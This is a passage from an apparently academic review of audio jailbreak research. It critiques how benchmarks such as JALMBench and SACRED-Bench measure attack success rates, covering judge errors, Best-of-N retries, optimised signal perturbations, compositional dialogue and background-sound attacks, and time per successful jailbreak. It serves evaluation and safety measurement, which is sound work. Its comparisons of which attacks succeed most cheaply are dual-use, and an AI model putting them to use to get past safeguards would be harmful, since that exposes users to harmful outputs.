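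JALMBench lacks a baseline with a matching number of tries, because each plain request got only one. Repeating the same recording wouldn't fix this, because Peng and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next word, which normally gives the same answer every time. The extra tries would need new recordings. The researchers did generate the requests in nine synthetic voices, with average success rates between 21.9% and 24.5%, but they report each voice separately. The share of requests that succeeded in at least one voice would have been a useful baseline for the 18 audio edits.

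JALMBench's figure for plain requests was measured with models that always choose the most probable word, but most people use assistants that pick words partly at random. Such an assistant might refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth, and the figure doesn't cover that risk. The same questions about how many attempts to allow arise in any comparison of SACRED-Bench's compositional attacks with perturbation attacks.

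### How judge errors change a rate

Even with comparable estimands, a judge makes mistakes. It can record a success in two ways, by recognising a harmful response or by wrongly flagging a harmless one. Let $t$ be the share of harmful responses that it recognises (the true positive rate) and $f$ the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags (the false positive rate). If the true success rate is $\alpha$, a fraction $\alpha$ of responses are harmful and $1-\alpha$ are harmless. The expected measured rate is therefore

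$$t\alpha+f(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a fairly accurate judge can make two equally vulnerable systems appear to differ. In their example, both systems have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful responses recognised | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless responses wrongly flagged | 16% | 30% |
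| Accuracy of the judge | 80% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

For System B, the measured rate is $0.9\times0.5+0.3\times0.5=0.60$. The judge misses fewer harmful responses from B but raises more false alarms, and these cancel out in its accuracy. They don't cancel out in the success rate. Reporting that a judge is 80% accurate, or even that it is equally accurate on both systems, is therefore not enough. With $t$ and $f$ known for each system, one can solve for the true rate:

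$$\alpha=\frac{\text{measured rate}-f}{t-f}$$

This gives 50% for both. The correction works only if someone has measured the two error rates separately for each system and each attack.

For *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on defending audio models, human annotators checked 500 responses from five models and found 186 unsafe, while the judge flagged 226. The judge missed three unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, so $t$ is 98% and $f$ is 14%. In all 43, the model had clearly refused and then discussed the subject harmlessly, for example by explaining the danger. The measured rate for this sample was 45%, eight points above the true rate. Judge errors on audio models can also lower the measured rate. Chen, Kim and colleagues estimated that their judge understated the success rate of a perturbation attack by about ten points.

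False alarms add up over repeated tries, just as real successes do. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. If a model never gives a harmful answer and the judge's errors are independent, the judge will still record a success for 39.5% of requests after 50 tries. At Best-of-N's 600 tries, a judge that wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 harmless responses would record a success for 45% of requests. Errors on the same request are unlikely to be independent, so these figures are illustrations, not estimates for any benchmark. They show why a judge accurate enough for single-try attacks may be too inaccurate for Best-of-N.

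### Why the errors may differ between families

A judge's error rates depend on the responses it grades, and attacks can change what those responses look like. Perturbations can make a model produce odd or broken text. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that text attacks with nonsense suffixes do this, because others have found that judges mistake some made-up or irrelevant answers for successful jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues' classifier flagged responses containing only an end-of-text marker until they filtered these out. The audio perturbations tested on LLaMA-Omni removed its stock refusals but also lowered its rate of compliance, which would mislead any judge that looks only for refusals.

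Compositional attacks pose a different problem, because whether a response is harmful may depend on what was in the recording. A judge that is given only the typed question and the answer may miss a successful attack. Giving the judge the hidden goal may cause it to wrongly flag a response that only describes the sound or repeats what the speakers said.

The tests by Nguyen and colleagues show how widely judges can disagree about attacks on text. Across 150 cases on three models, the fine-tuned classifier counted no successes for DeepInception's stories, while the larger model with scoring instructions counted 56. For requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, the classifier counted 94 successes and the larger model four. A search for refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 translated requests as successes, the highest of the eight attacks. On one model, 31 of the 50 answers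 selected for the classifier had only translated the request back into English.

No judge was consistently the strictest, and changing the judge moved the same attack from first place to last. None of these studies measured judge error for both perturbation and compositional attacks on audio, so the bias could favour either family.

### How far to trust JALMBench's judge

Peng and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-4o, more thoroughly than most. It gave the same verdict on three repeated runs for more than 99% of 1,080 responses. Two other language models largely agreed with it, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.913, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators was higher, with a Cohen's kappa (a similar measure) of 0.97.

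*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for safety judges. It tested four widely used judges against 6,642 human labels for responses from four open text models under five kinds of attack. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only a little more than half the time on average. Accuracy also varied with the combination of attack and model. On plain requests, one judge classified 45% of one model's responses correctly and 58% of another's.

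Responses wrongly flagged as harmful inflated the success rate of Best-of-N the most. In one comparison, it had the highest measured success rate of any attack, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that were actually harmful.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That leaves out nearly all the plain refusals, which any judge gets right, so the coin-flip result describes how judges perform on difficult cases, not on a whole benchmark. The paper also didn't test GPT-4o. But the success rate is counted from flagged responses, and when an attack gets hundreds of tries, one wrong flag is enough to count it as a success.

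The human check in JALMBench also covers few responses per attack. Peng and colleagues picked one judged success and one judged failure for each combination of attack and model. This would give 216 responses, but they report 180. With 12 models, the check includes at most 12 judged successes for Best-of-N. Even if all 12 were correct, the true share of false successes could be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level. All three errors they found were false successes, but they don't report which attacks these came from.

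Agreement between judge models is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with people. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were sometimes nearly unanimous about the responses to a request and still consistently wrong. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, two recent judges disagreed, giving the same two models success rates that differed by about 30%.

JALMBench's large gaps, such as the one between plain requests and AdvWave, are too big for plausible judge error to explain, but such error could account for the small ones. Persuasive rewording and Best-of-N are 1.5 points apart, and a slightly higher rate of false alarms on either would reverse their order.

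### When no rate is needed

Many red-teamers would reply that they aren't trying to measure anything. They want to know whether a model can fail in a particular way, and one genuine harmful response proves that it can, however many tries it took. A person can read that response instead of relying on a judge. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this. Their argument is about success rates that people might compare, and they say red-teaming is often valuable as an "existence proof" that turns up failures nobody had thought of.

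This reply justifies much of the work on audio attacks. A developer who learns that a model will answer a harmful request hidden in a dialogue has something to fix, whether it happens 5% or 80% of the time. High-budget results are also useful, since a user alone with a model can keep trying all night. A service with millions of users will meet rare failures every day, while someone who plays a sound near a stranger's phone may get only one chance. Each of these threats has its own estimand, and a success rate with 600 tries is a reasonable measure of the threat from the lone user.

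Many of the conclusions in this literature are comparative, such as that one attack is stronger than another, that discrete tokens are safer than continuous features, or that a defence works. A single example of a failure can't support any of these, because nearly every model and defence fails at least once. Examples also can't show that a model is safe. If a request succeeds 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 tries will all fail, so even a long run of refusals has to be reported as a rate, with the attack budget and margin of error.

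## Do compositional attacks succeed more often than perturbation attacks?

Yang and colleagues make the strongest published claim that compositional attacks succeed more often. They compared SACRED-Bench with two older audio attacks, which they call "perturbation-based". On Gemini 2.5 Pro, SACRED-Bench had an attack success rate of 66.75%, compared with 13.41% and 23.00% for the older attacks. They conclude that attacks using meaning and context are "fundamentally more effective at bypassing modern safety alignments" than changes to the signal.

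The gap is large, but the results being compared measure different things. Neither of the older attacks optimises a change to the signal, so the comparison includes no perturbation attack.

### The two baselines

Both baselines come from JALMBench. One is the typed request with a single harmful word spelled aloud, which is itself a very simple compositional attack. The other is the set of 18 preset edits to a spoken request. These edits alter the signal, but no algorithm searches for settings that work.

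Other attacks in the same benchmark were much stronger. In Peng and colleagues' tests, AdvWave's black-box mode succeeded 96.2% of the time on average, compared with 54.2% for the edits. That mode rewrites the words, so it wouldn't have been a proper perturbation baseline either, but a comparison with it could easily have had the opposite result.

Yang and colleagues couldn't run a gradient attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro because Google doesn't release its weights. But their comparison also included Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, which anyone can download, and Fang and colleagues have attacked both with gradients. The table lists Fang and colleagues' result on Qwen3-Omni alongside those from two other studies.

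| Attack on Qwen3-Omni | Tries per request | Success rate | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised perturbation | Gradient search on the model itself | 87% | Fang and colleagues |
| SACRED-Bench dialogues | 1 | 84.8% | Yang and colleagues |
| Request inside a story | 1 | 45% | Feng and colleagues |
| Best-of-N with varied voices | 20 | 24% | Feng and colleagues |
| Preset audio edits | 18 | 12% | Yang and colleagues |
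| One harmful word spelled aloud | 1 | 8.9% | Yang and colleagues |
| Best-of-N with signal edits | 20 | 1% | Feng and colleagues |

The three studies used different requests and judges, so we can't draw conclusions from the order of the top two rows. The optimised perturbation succeeded 87% of the time and the preset edits 12%, a gap that is harder to attribute to those differences. Although both attacks change only the signal, a gap this large makes preset edits a poor substitute for optimisation. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the optimised perturbation succeeded 65% of the time and the SACRED-Bench dialogues 87.0%. Even in this loose comparison, neither type of attack consistently succeeds more often.

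### Wrong answers and harmful answers

For overlapping speech and background sound, SACRED-Bench counts a wrong answer to its yes-or-no question as a successful attack. The baselines are requests for harmful help, so they succeed only if the model complies in some way.

A model that can't make out anything in a recording will probably answer no when asked whether the recording contains anything harmful, so an attack meant to hide harmful content succeeds. If the same model receives a typed request whose key word is spelled aloud, it doesn't know what to help with, and a judge looking for harmful answers records a failure. Poor speech recognition therefore raises the success rate of the first attack and lowers that of the second.

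Yes-or-no questions also need a control with harmless recordings. A model that approves everything gets a 100% attack success rate on harmful recordings, and a model that answers by coin toss gets about 50%. Qwen2-Audio's rate was 100% for both overlapping speech and background sound. Yang and colleagues report results on harmless recordings only for their own guard model, so we can't tell whether Qwen2-Audio missed the harm in every recording or approves everything.

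The dialogues are the part of SACRED-Bench most like the baselines, because the model has to answer an open-ended question. Leaving out confused responses lowers the dialogues' success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 55.12%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged its own responses, which is a weakness, but human annotators agreed with it on 91% of a sample of 50 dialogues. The fairest comparison is therefore 55.12% against 13.41% and 23.00% for the baselines, which is a smaller gap than the published one but still large.

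### Unequal tries and unmatched requests

The dialogues were at a disadvantage because each had one attempt, while the edits probably had 18 per request. Yang and colleagues edited 100 requests in 18 ways each, making 1,800 recordings, and they report success rates in whole percentages for every model. That would be unlikely if they had counted each recording separately, so they most likely counted a request as a success if any of its 18 versions worked.

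The choice of requests may have raised the dialogues' success rate. JALMBench and SACRED-Bench both draw on AdvBench, HarmBench and MM-SafetyBench. Peng and colleagues removed the harmless requests from these lists, such as one for commodity-trading strategies. If requests like that remain in SACRED-Bench, models will answer them readily. This is only a guess, but it would help explain why more than half of the typed instructions in Yang and colleagues' ablation succeeded on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The background-sound recordings contain no harmful request to match to a baseline.

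The dialogues probably work better on Gemini 2.5 Pro than a spelled-out word, which is a simpler compositional attack, or the 18 preset edits, which were not optimised.

### How the overall score is put together

The 66.75% is an average weighted by the number of recordings of each type:

$$\text{overall rate}=\frac{\sum_k n_k r_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of recordings of type $k$ and $r_k$ is the success rate for that type. Yang and colleagues give the numbers twice, and the two versions conflict. The caption to their main results has 1,364 dialogues and 717 recordings of background sound. An appendix has these the other way round. Both have 400 recordings of overlapping speech. With the caption's numbers, the score for Gemini 2.5 Pro is

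$$\frac{400\times37.25+1364\times63.93+717\times88.56}{2481}=66.75$$

and with the appendix's numbers it is 73.17.

The percentages show which is right. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 63.93% for dialogues is 872 out of 1,364, and no whole number out of 717 gives that figure. Similarly, GPT-4o's 99.58% for background sound is 714 out of 717, and no whole number out of 1,364 gives it. A later study, described below, also reports 1,364 dialogues. The correct average is therefore 66.75%. The table comparing these attacks with the older ones gives 65.41%, perhaps left over from an earlier calculation.

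Even a correct average can mislead. The table recalculates the overall score for four models under different weights.

| Model | Published weights | Each type counts equally | Appendix's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 63.2% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 70.1% | 75.4% | 82.0% |
| Kimi-Audio | 70.1% | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 81.5% | 75.7% | 83.7% |

Qwen3-Omni looks 11 points more vulnerable than GPT-4o with the published weights, but the two are level if each attack type counts equally. GPT-4o and Kimi-Audio tie in the first column and differ by five points in the last. Nobody knows how often real attackers would use each type, so no set of weights is natural, and the three separate rates are more informative than any average.

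Those separate rates do support a narrower claim, that Gemini 2.5 Pro's safeguards often missed harm carried by background sound or conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to flag 635 of the 717 recordings with harmful background sound, and it gave harmful answers to more than half of the dialogues. GPT-4o failed to flag 714 of the same recordings. People could hear the harm, as two listeners each noticed it in 24 of 25 sampled recordings. Neither model approves everything, since GPT-4o flagged 27% of the overlapping speech and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 63%. The claim holds however often perturbation attacks succeed. Both models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

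### The same 100 requests on ten models

Feng and colleagues avoided most of these problems by running every attack on the same 100 harmful requests, with the same judge, against ten open models that received only audio. On average, Best-of-N with varied voices succeeded more often (45.8%) than a story (37.6%), but Best-of-N had 20 tries and the story had one.

The first of the 20 tries was always the unaltered recording, so with only one try, both versions of Best-of-N are just the plain spoken request, which succeeded 7.1% of the time. The varied voices' lead over the story comes entirely from the other 19 tries. Feng and colleagues didn't try 20 different stories per request, so we don't know how often storytelling would succeed with as many tries.

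The averages also hide large differences between models. These are five of the ten:

| Model | Plain request | Story, 1 try | Varied voices, 20 tries | Signal edits, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22% | 5% | 55% | 62% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 2% | 20% | 53% | 13% |
| MOSS-Audio-8B | 7% | 35% | 59% | 34% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0% | 45% | 24% | 1% |
| Voxtral Small | 19% | 86% | 66% | 40% |

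Varied voices succeeded more often than the story on seven of the ten models, and less often on Qwen3-Omni and the two Voxtral models. Signal edits succeeded more often than the story only on Audio Flamingo 3, where the story did worse than asking outright. Without that model, the average success rate is 41% for the story and 18% for signal edits. The one-point difference on MOSS-Audio-8B comes from a single request.

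These attacks represent the two families poorly, since a story is only loosely compositional and random edits are not optimised. Feng and colleagues used no overlapping voices or harmful background sounds. They also ran no gradient attacks, and they list white-box attacks among the study's omissions. Their results do show that one attempt with changed wording usually succeeds more often than 20 attempts with random signal edits. Optimised perturbations may behave quite differently, as the results on Qwen3-Omni suggest.

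### Cost per success

Feng and colleagues also timed each attack, which lets us compare attacks that use different numbers of tries. If an attack takes $T$ seconds per request on average, including failures, and succeeds on a share $\alpha$ of requests, the attacker needs about $1/\alpha$ requests, or $T/\alpha$ seconds, for each success. The last column below comes from this formula.

| Attack | Tries | Success rate | Seconds per request | Seconds per success |
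|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | 7.1% | 3.3 | 47 |
| Jailbreak prompt read aloud | 1 | 17.6% | 10.7 | 61 |
| Request hidden among harmless tasks | 1 | 16.5% | 11.2 | 68 |
| Story | 1 | 37.6% | 11.9 | 32 |
| Best-of-N, varied voices | 20 | 45.8% | 74.8 | 163 |
| Best-of-N, signal edits | 20 | 22.3% | 58.5 | 262 |

The story takes the least time per success. Best-of-N with varied voices has a higher success rate but takes five times as long per success. Surprisingly, the plain request comes second. It rarely works, but each attempt takes so little time that it produces successes faster than reading out a jailbreak prompt.

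These times depend a good deal on how the researchers batched the work. They synthesised plain requests 64 at a time, stories and other rewritten requests 16 at a time, and varied voices 24 at a time. Synthesis took 0.3 seconds for a plain request and 4.1 seconds for a story, a 13-fold difference, although the story recordings were only about four times as long. Someone attacking one request at a time wouldn't benefit from large batches, so a plain request would probably take them longer than these figures suggest. The signal edits took 33 of their 58 seconds because the software applied them to one recording at a time.

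Some of the time is also spent on work an attacker can do in advance. None of these recordings was tailored to a particular model, so one set would work for all ten. Counting only the time spent querying the model and judging its answers, a success takes 18 seconds with the story, 43 with the plain request, 68 with varied voices and 112 with signal edits. These four rank in the same order as when preparation time is included.

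Time per success is a useful measure for an attacker who doesn't care which requests succeed. For someone who wants an answer to one particular question, Best-of-N may be worth a minute's wait because it succeeds on more requests. That person would sensibly try the story first and use Best-of-N only if it fails. Nobody has reported how often the two attacks succeed on the same requests, so the combined success rate is unknown.

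Peng and colleagues found a similar trade-off in JALMBench. Attacks that succeeded on more than 60% of requests typically needed at least 100 seconds, while the spelled-out word and the preset edits succeeded on around 40% within about ten seconds. They stop timing repeated attacks at the first success, so their times seem to leave out requests that never succeeded. Those times therefore can't be combined with the ones in the table.

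There is no comparable figure for gradient attacks, and the answer would depend on how often the attacker reuses the result. Suppose that building a universal perturbation takes $F$ seconds, that each use takes $c$ seconds, and that the attacker uses it on $m$ requests. The time per success is

$$\frac{F/m+c}{\alpha}$$

If a hypothetical perturbation takes an hour to build and three seconds to use, and works 80% of the time, then using it on ten requests takes 454 seconds per success. Using it on a thousand takes about eight seconds per success, far less than the story takes. The time per success doesn't fall this way if the perturbation has to be optimised again for every request.

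### Closer comparisons

JALMBench contains one result that comes close to a direct comparison, although Peng and colleagues don't present it as one. They tested AdvWave's white-box mode, a true perturbation attack, with the same requests and judge as the spelled-out word. On SpeechGPT, AdvWave succeeded 72.4% of the time, while the spelled-out word did worse than the plain request, which succeeded 20.7% of the time. But spelling out a word is about the weakest compositional attack one could choose, so this is not a fair test of composition, just as preset edits are not a fair test of perturbation.

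The dialogues from SACRED-Bench have had one independent test alongside other attacks. Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, a paper mainly about a defence, first measured how often six undefended models gave unsafe responses to three sets of recordings. The first set came from AJailBench, a benchmark that includes text jailbreaks read aloud. The second combined JALMBench's spelled-out words with plain requests in varied voices and languages, and the third was the dialogues. Llama Guard 3 judged all the responses. These are the results for four of the models:

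| Model | AJailBench | JALMBench selection | SACRED-Bench dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 7.9% | 16.9% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 12.55% | 16.7% | 42.45% |
| Voxtral Small | 18.9% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Ultravox v0.5 | 7.2% | 4.4% | 0.4% |

The dialogues did best on three of these models, though their lead on Gemma 4 is negligible. They hardly worked on Ultravox. The requests still differ between the three sets. The sets are also fixed collections of recordings, so nobody optimised them against each of the six models, and the study doesn't compare the dialogues with perturbation attacks tuned to their targets.

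Yang and colleagues reported that 96.48% of the dialogues succeeded against Qwen2-Audio, while Liao and colleagues found unsafe responses to 42.45%. Liao and colleagues may have tested only part of the set or worded their questions differently, but the most likely reason for most of the gap is the scoring. They counted responses that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe, whereas Yang and colleagues also counted confused answers. The 54-point difference between these two results for the same attack is larger than the gap in the original claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

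### An experiment that would settle it

No published study has yet run an optimised perturbation and a strong compositional attack on the same models with the same requests, scoring rule and budget. The experiment isn't especially difficult. It would need several open models and a list of harmful requests that each exist in two versions: a plain spoken one and a compositional one, such as a dialogue with an indirect question. The researchers would then send each version to the model both with and without an optimised perturbation. That gives four success rates:

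| | No perturbation | Optimised perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | $\alpha_{00}$ | $\alpha_{01}$ |
| Compositional version | $\alpha_{10}$ | $\alpha_{11}$ |

The difference $\alpha_{10}-\alpha_{01}$ answers the question directly for a given model and budget. The fourth cell is worth the extra work because it helps to show whether the two kinds of attack exploit the same weakness. If their effects simply add up, then

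$$\alpha_{11}-\alpha_{10}-\alpha_{01}+\alpha_{00}=0$$

A positive value would mean that each attack makes the other more effective. A negative value would suggest that they overlap, unless the success rates are already too high for their effects to add up.

Both attacks also need controls. Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins found that random noise sometimes made SALMONN comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, so the recordings in the left-hand column should also be tested with unoptimised noise of the same energy. The dialogues need a counterpart of the same length in which a speaker makes the harmful request openly. Otherwise a success might come from the length of the recording and not from how the parts combine.

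One judge should grade all four cells without knowing which attack produced each response, and people should check samples of its grades from each cell separately. The budget is harder to equalise because counting submissions to the target leaves out the computation used in gradient search. The study could therefore report success after one, five and 20 submissions, alongside total computing time.

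The list of requests would have to be longer than most. Let $d$ be the true gap between two attacks and $q$ the share of requests on which exactly one of them works. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the number of requests needed is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{q}+0.84\sqrt{q-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

If one attack succeeds and the other fails on 40% of requests, detecting a ten-point gap in success rate on one model takes about 310 requests. With 100 requests, the gap would have to be about 18 points.

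Closed models need a separate test because any perturbation an outsider sends them has to be built on a different model or encoder. *SoundBreak* (2026), which studied audio perturbations against models that take three kinds of input, found that the attacks survived simulated room echoes but transferred poorly between models and encoders. Compositional attacks that use a dialogue or a background sound don't depend on this transfer. They would therefore probably succeed more often than perturbations on closed models, even if perturbations succeeded more often on every open one. That result would reflect the attacker's lack of access more than any resistance to noise in the closed models.

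## Telling a refusal from a failure to hear

The comparison of SACRED-Bench with older attacks suggests that a model with poor hearing may look safe when asked for harmful help and unsafe when asked whether a recording is suitable for a child. A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be.

Suppose a model understands a share $u$ of harmful recordings and responds badly to a share $v$ of those. Suppose also that it never gives harmful help with a recording it has misunderstood, but always approves one. Its failure rates on the two tests are then

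$$\text{asked for help: } uv\qquad\qquad\text{asked about suitability: } uv+(1-u)$$

With $v=0.4$, a model that understands half the recordings fails 20% of the time on the first test and 70% on the second. A model that understands 90% of them fails 36% of the time on the first test and 46% on the second. Both models fail on the same share of the recordings they understand, but the one that understands more looks less safe on the first test and safer on the second.

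### Safe by accident

A harmless response is "safe by accident" if the model gave it only because it misunderstood the input. The term comes from *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025), a study of vision-language models. *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to speech. The paper's benchmark, RedVox, uses recordings of real people speaking English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, whereas most audio safety tests use synthetic English speech.

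Fifty-two volunteer researchers adapted the requests from two text benchmarks, one on dangerous or illegal activities and one on stereotypes. In about a quarter of the requests, a volunteer reads the harmful part aloud and a typed question follows. For example, the recording might claim that women are less logical than men, and the question asks whether that is true. In the rest, the whole request is typed and the recording contains only silence, ambient noise or babble. Half the volunteers agreed to release their recordings, so the results cover 3,414 of the 6,118 requests.

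GPT-5.5 judged whether each response was harmful and whether it related to the request. "Controversial" responses were neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. The last column is 100% minus the other three.

| Model | Unsafe | Controversial | Safe by accident | Safe and understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-2 | 1.1% | 3.2% | 9.9% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 86.3% |
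| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1% | 13.2% | 0.3% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 3.4% | 7.5% | 1.3% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 4 | 5.4% | 12.4% | 2.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.9% | 13.6% | 3.5% | 72.0% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 16.1% | 16.8% | 4.8% | 62.3% |
| Voxtral | 21.9% | 18.4% | 0.8% | 58.9% |

GPT-realtime-2 gave the fewest unsafe responses, but nearly one in ten of its responses was safe only because the model misunderstood the request, so it comes third in the last column. Voxtral almost never misunderstood a request and gave the most unsafe responses.

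The importance of these accidents depends on how GPT-realtime-2 would have responded if it had understood the requests. If it had answered all of them harmfully, its unsafe rate would be 11.0%, about the same as Qwen2-Audio's. If it had treated them like the requests it did understand, the rate would be 1.2%, still the lowest of the eight models. The lower figure is more plausible, but nobody has tested it.

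Accidental responses made up 16% of GPT-realtime-2's responses in German, compared with 8% in English. The model also gave more accidental responses to non-native speakers of English than to native speakers, so the choice of voices in a test can change how safe the model looks. Some accidental responses are not failures to hear, because the 9.9% also covers the requests with typed harmful content, where the recording contained nothing the model needed.

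The judge worked only from transcripts. Its agreement with people on whether responses related to the request scored 0.94 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement. This score is weak evidence that the judge can spot misunderstandings, because only nine of the 250 responses that people checked were unrelated. A judge that called every response related would have scored about 0.96.

*VoxSafeBench* shows how misunderstandings can reverse a ranking. In one task, a child asks how to do something that is reasonable for an adult, such as replacing a ceiling light bulb. Gemini 3 Pro took the child's voice into account in 39.5% of its responses and Kimi-Audio in 0.3%. Kimi-Audio looks more careful only if the models are ranked by how often they simply answered, which was 33.3% of the time for Kimi-Audio and 59.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. The rest of Kimi-Audio's responses were broken, off-topic or too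 generic to reflect the child's voice.

### The controls in SACRED-Bench

For two of its three types of recording, SACRED-Bench asks the model whether the recording is suitable, so failing to hear the harm would raise the attack success rate. Yang and colleagues first checked that people could hear it. Two listeners, one of them an author, each heard 25 recordings of overlapping speech and 25 with harmful background sound. They noticed the harm in 98% and 96% of cases. This is good evidence that the harm is audible, although every recording in the test was harmful, so a listener who expected harm each time would have scored 100%.

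Yang and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe the overlapping speech. For 93% of the recordings, it either described both voices correctly or declined to describe one for safety reasons. When asked whether the recordings were suitable, it approved 37.25% of them. Even if those included all of the other 7%, it approved at least 30% of the recordings despite being able to describe them. Failure to hear therefore explains at most about a fifth of Gemini's errors on overlapping speech. Yang and colleagues report no such check for the other models, or for background sound, where the attack succeeded most often.

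The third control is a set of 400 harmless recordings. One version of the paper gives results on harmless recordings only for the team's own guard model, but a preprint from February 2026 gives them for every model tested. These results help to show whether a model with a high attack success rate simply approves everything. A convenient summary is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of harmful recordings flagged}+\text{share of harmless recordings approved}\right)$$

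A model that guesses at random has a balanced accuracy of 50% on average, and so does one that always gives the same verdict. Qwen2-Audio flagged none of the recordings with harmful background sound and wrongly flagged five of the harmless ones (1.25%). Its balanced accuracy is therefore (0 + 98.75)/2, or 49.4%. The table gives the same calculation for other models.

| Model | Harmless recordings flagged | Balanced accuracy, overlapping speech | Balanced accuracy, background sound |
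|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00% | 80.9% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.75% | 75.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75% | 63.1% | 49.8% |
| Kimi-Audio | 4.75% | 63.1% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.25% | 49.4% | 49.4% |

None of these models did much better than chance on background sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 55% reflects some ability, since the model flagged 11% of the harmful recordings and only 1% of the harmless ones. GPT-4o flagged 3 of 717 harmful recordings and 3 of 400 harmless ones.

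Yang and colleagues take the low false alarm rates as evidence that the better models have better safeguards and aren't just refusing more. That is reasonable for Gemini 2.5 Pro on overlapping speech. For Qwen2-Audio, a low rate is little evidence of good safeguards, because the model flagged almost nothing.

They also combine the two kinds of error into a single rate, weighted by the number of recordings. With 2,481 harmful recordings and 400 harmless ones, a model that flagged or refused everything would have an error rate of 13.9%, compared with 63.15% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Balanced accuracy doesn't reward indiscriminate refusal this way.

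### Why a model approves a harmful recording

A balanced accuracy near 50% means that a model's verdict hardly depends on whether the recording is harmful, but several causes could produce that score. Qwen2-Audio may not have detected the background sounds, or it may have detected them and judged them harmless. It may also have misinterpreted the question, for instance by judging only the main speaker's words.

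Qwen2-Audio approved every harmful recording, but probably not because it tends to answer yes, since Yang and colleagues' examples include questions where yes means approval and others where no does. It can also recognise some harmful speech, because in JALMBench only 7.3% of plain spoken harmful requests succeeded against it. But those were requests for help, and a model trained to refuse them might still fail to warn a parent about the same words. Playing the harmful passage by itself, with the same question about suitability, would show whether the overlap mattered, but Yang and colleagues don't report that test.

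VoxSafeBench includes a task very similar to the one with background sound, where the model must judge whether an ordinary spoken explanation is suitable when sexual sounds play behind it. Accuracy on the unsafe recordings ranged from 27.0% for Qwen3-Omni to 66.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the researchers described the sound in words, gave the text to three language models and kept the safest answer for each case, accuracy was 100%. This confirms that the cases have a clear right answer, but not that each audio model would have found it from the text.

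The researchers therefore also asked each audio model a direct question about the sound or speaker, such as whether the speaker was a child or an adult. The strongest models usually answered correctly but failed to act on the same information when responding to a request, so hearing is not their main problem. Still, choosing between "child" and "adult" is easier than noticing a child's voice unprompted, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model noticed the voice when it answered the original request. All the requests did come with a general reminder, though, that voices and background sounds might matter.

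Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, test understanding and refusal separately for assistants in devices such as smart glasses. The models receive first-person video with a harmful spoken request. Apart from recording whether each model refused, the researchers asked it what the user wanted to do, and whether that could harm anyone, whom and how. A model had understood a request if it identified the intended action and gave a sufficiently accurate account of the harm. These are the results for four of the nine models, as shares of 2,902 requests:

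| Model | Refused, understood | Refused, not understood | Unsafe answer, understood | Unsafe answer, not understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.9% | 11.2% | 9.9% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.1% | 7.2% | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| VITA-1.5 | 4.3% | 21.7% | 9.4% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 13.9% | 9.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and VITA-1.5 refused similar shares of the requests, 23% and 26%. Qwen had understood most of the requests it refused, while VITA had understood only about one in six. Gemini 3 Flash gave unsafe answers to half of the requests it understood, and better audio comprehension would not fix those answers.

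The two parts of the test also help distinguish failure to understand a request from failure to recognise the danger in it. VITA-1.5 identified what the user wanted only 33.7% of the time. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni did so 75.3% of the time but recognised the harm in only 37.4% of cases. A weakness of the method is that asking about harm may prompt a model to identify a danger it had missed when answering the request.

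Aloufi and colleagues instead check comprehension first and score safety only where the model understood the input. This avoids counting a model as safe because it misunderstood a request, but it effectively tests each model on a different set of inputs. A model that is poor at understanding audio is scored mainly on the clearest recordings, which may not contain the most difficult requests.

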